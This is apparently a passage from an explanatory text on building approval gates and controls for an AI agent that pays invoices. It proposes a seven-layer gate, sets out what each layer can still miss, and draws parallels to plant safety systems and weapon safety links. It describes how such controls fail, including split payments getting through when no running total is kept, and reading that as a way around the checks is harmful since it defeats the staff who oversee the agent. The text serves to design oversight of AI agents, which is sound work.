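An override gives staff an official way to act when the normal gate is too slow or has broken down, but it is also a second route to the action. If 2% of payments use an override that misses 10% of bad requests, and the normal gate misses 1%, the overall miss rate rises only from 1% to 1.18%. But an attacker will send every request through the override, where 10% will get through.

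Designers can avoid many overrides by requiring approval to start something but not to stop it. In an emergency, the urgent step is often to stop something, which rarely needs an approval gate. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to let the people overseeing them, as appropriate, halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. Likewise, anyone at the firm could be allowed to freeze payments, while restarting them would need approval.

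The remaining overrides need limits on scope and time, like those in a plant. Somebody other than the requester should decide whether there is an emergency, and the agent should have no part in that decision, because fraudsters routinely claim that a payment is urgent. A manager should review every use. If staff need the override every week, the normal gate is too strict or too slow, and the firm should fix it.

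### A layered design for the invoice agent

The firm can now assemble a gate for its payments. Most of the parts are cheap, and the expensive ones apply to few payments.

1. **One route to the bank.** Only the gateway can obtain the bank credential, and the firm has cancelled all older ones.
2. **A check against other records.** A simple program compares the invoice with the purchase order and the record of delivered goods, which accountants call a three-way match. It also compares the account number with the supplier record.
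3. **The bookkeeper's signature.** The phone shows the payee, account and amount from the actual request, and the passkey signs that request.
4. **A second approver for unusual payments.** New suppliers, changed account numbers and large sums need a manager, who calls the supplier on a number from the original contract and not from the invoice.
5. **Separate duties.** Whoever edits the supplier record cannot approve payments, and a colleague confirms each edit.
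6. **A running total.** The gateway adds up recent payments, so that many small ones cannot avoid the stricter check for a large one.
7. **A daily comparison with the bank statement.** Somebody who neither approves payments nor maintains the gateway looks for payments without an approval record.

Surapani and colleagues name the lack of limits on accumulated effects as one of the two main gaps in today's authorisation designs. A running total of payments is easy to forget because each payment looks harmless on its own. When Kodathala and colleagues tested ASU, payments split into small amounts got through every time without a running total, but adding one blocked them all.

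An automatic reviewer that screens payments first can send doubtful ones to the manager. Yang found that several conclusions about the reviewers reversed depending on whether "send to a person" counted as stopping an action. Sending a payment to a person stops it only if that person then examines it.

| What goes wrong | What should stop it | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A forged invoice has a new account number | The supplier record, then the manager's call | A forgery by someone who also controls the supplier's phone |
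| The agent requests 2,000 dollars instead of 200 | The purchase order, then the card | A wrong amount in the order itself |
| An employee invents a supplier | The colleague who confirms edits, and the missing delivery | Two employees who collude |
| The phone's page shows a false payment | The purchase order and supplier record | A payment that matches the records but that the bookkeeper would have refused |
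| A bug lets payments skip the gateway's checks | The daily comparison | Up to a day's payments |

The last row is the most problematic because the record check, the signature check and the running total all run in the gateway, where one bug can defeat all three. This is a large common-cause share for a design that appears to have seven layers. The daily comparison runs outside the gateway but detects a loss only after it has happened. A daily limit set at the bank would cap the loss, since the bank's computers enforce it whatever the gateway does.

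An ordinary 200-dollar bill passes the record check instantly and takes the bookkeeper perhaps half a minute. Only unusual payments need a second person and a phone call. If the gateway breaks down, the bookkeeper and the manager can pay an urgent bill together at the bank, and the next day's comparison will show it as an exception they have to explain.

#### What carries over to a plant or a weapon

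The single route carries over most directly. In a plant, people can change the safety controller's program only from a workstation on a separate network and with the key turned. In a nuclear weapon, the single route is the path through the strong links. Independent evidence carries over too, in a form close to Zanolini's two-source rule. A plant can compare two sensors that use different physical principles, and a modern warhead's two strong links need different signals.

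A system can refuse to act when in doubt if the action can be delayed, as with paying a bill. This does not work for a plant's automatic shutdown or a ship's missile defence, which must act without waiting for a person.

The daily comparison is least useful where harm is permanent. A bank can sometimes recall a payment that the firm reports the next morning, and a plant can use a similar check to find an altered safety program before it is needed. Reviewing records cannot undo a missile strike, so for a weapon, the layers that act beforehand must provide nearly all the protection, and it is worth spending much more to keep them independent.
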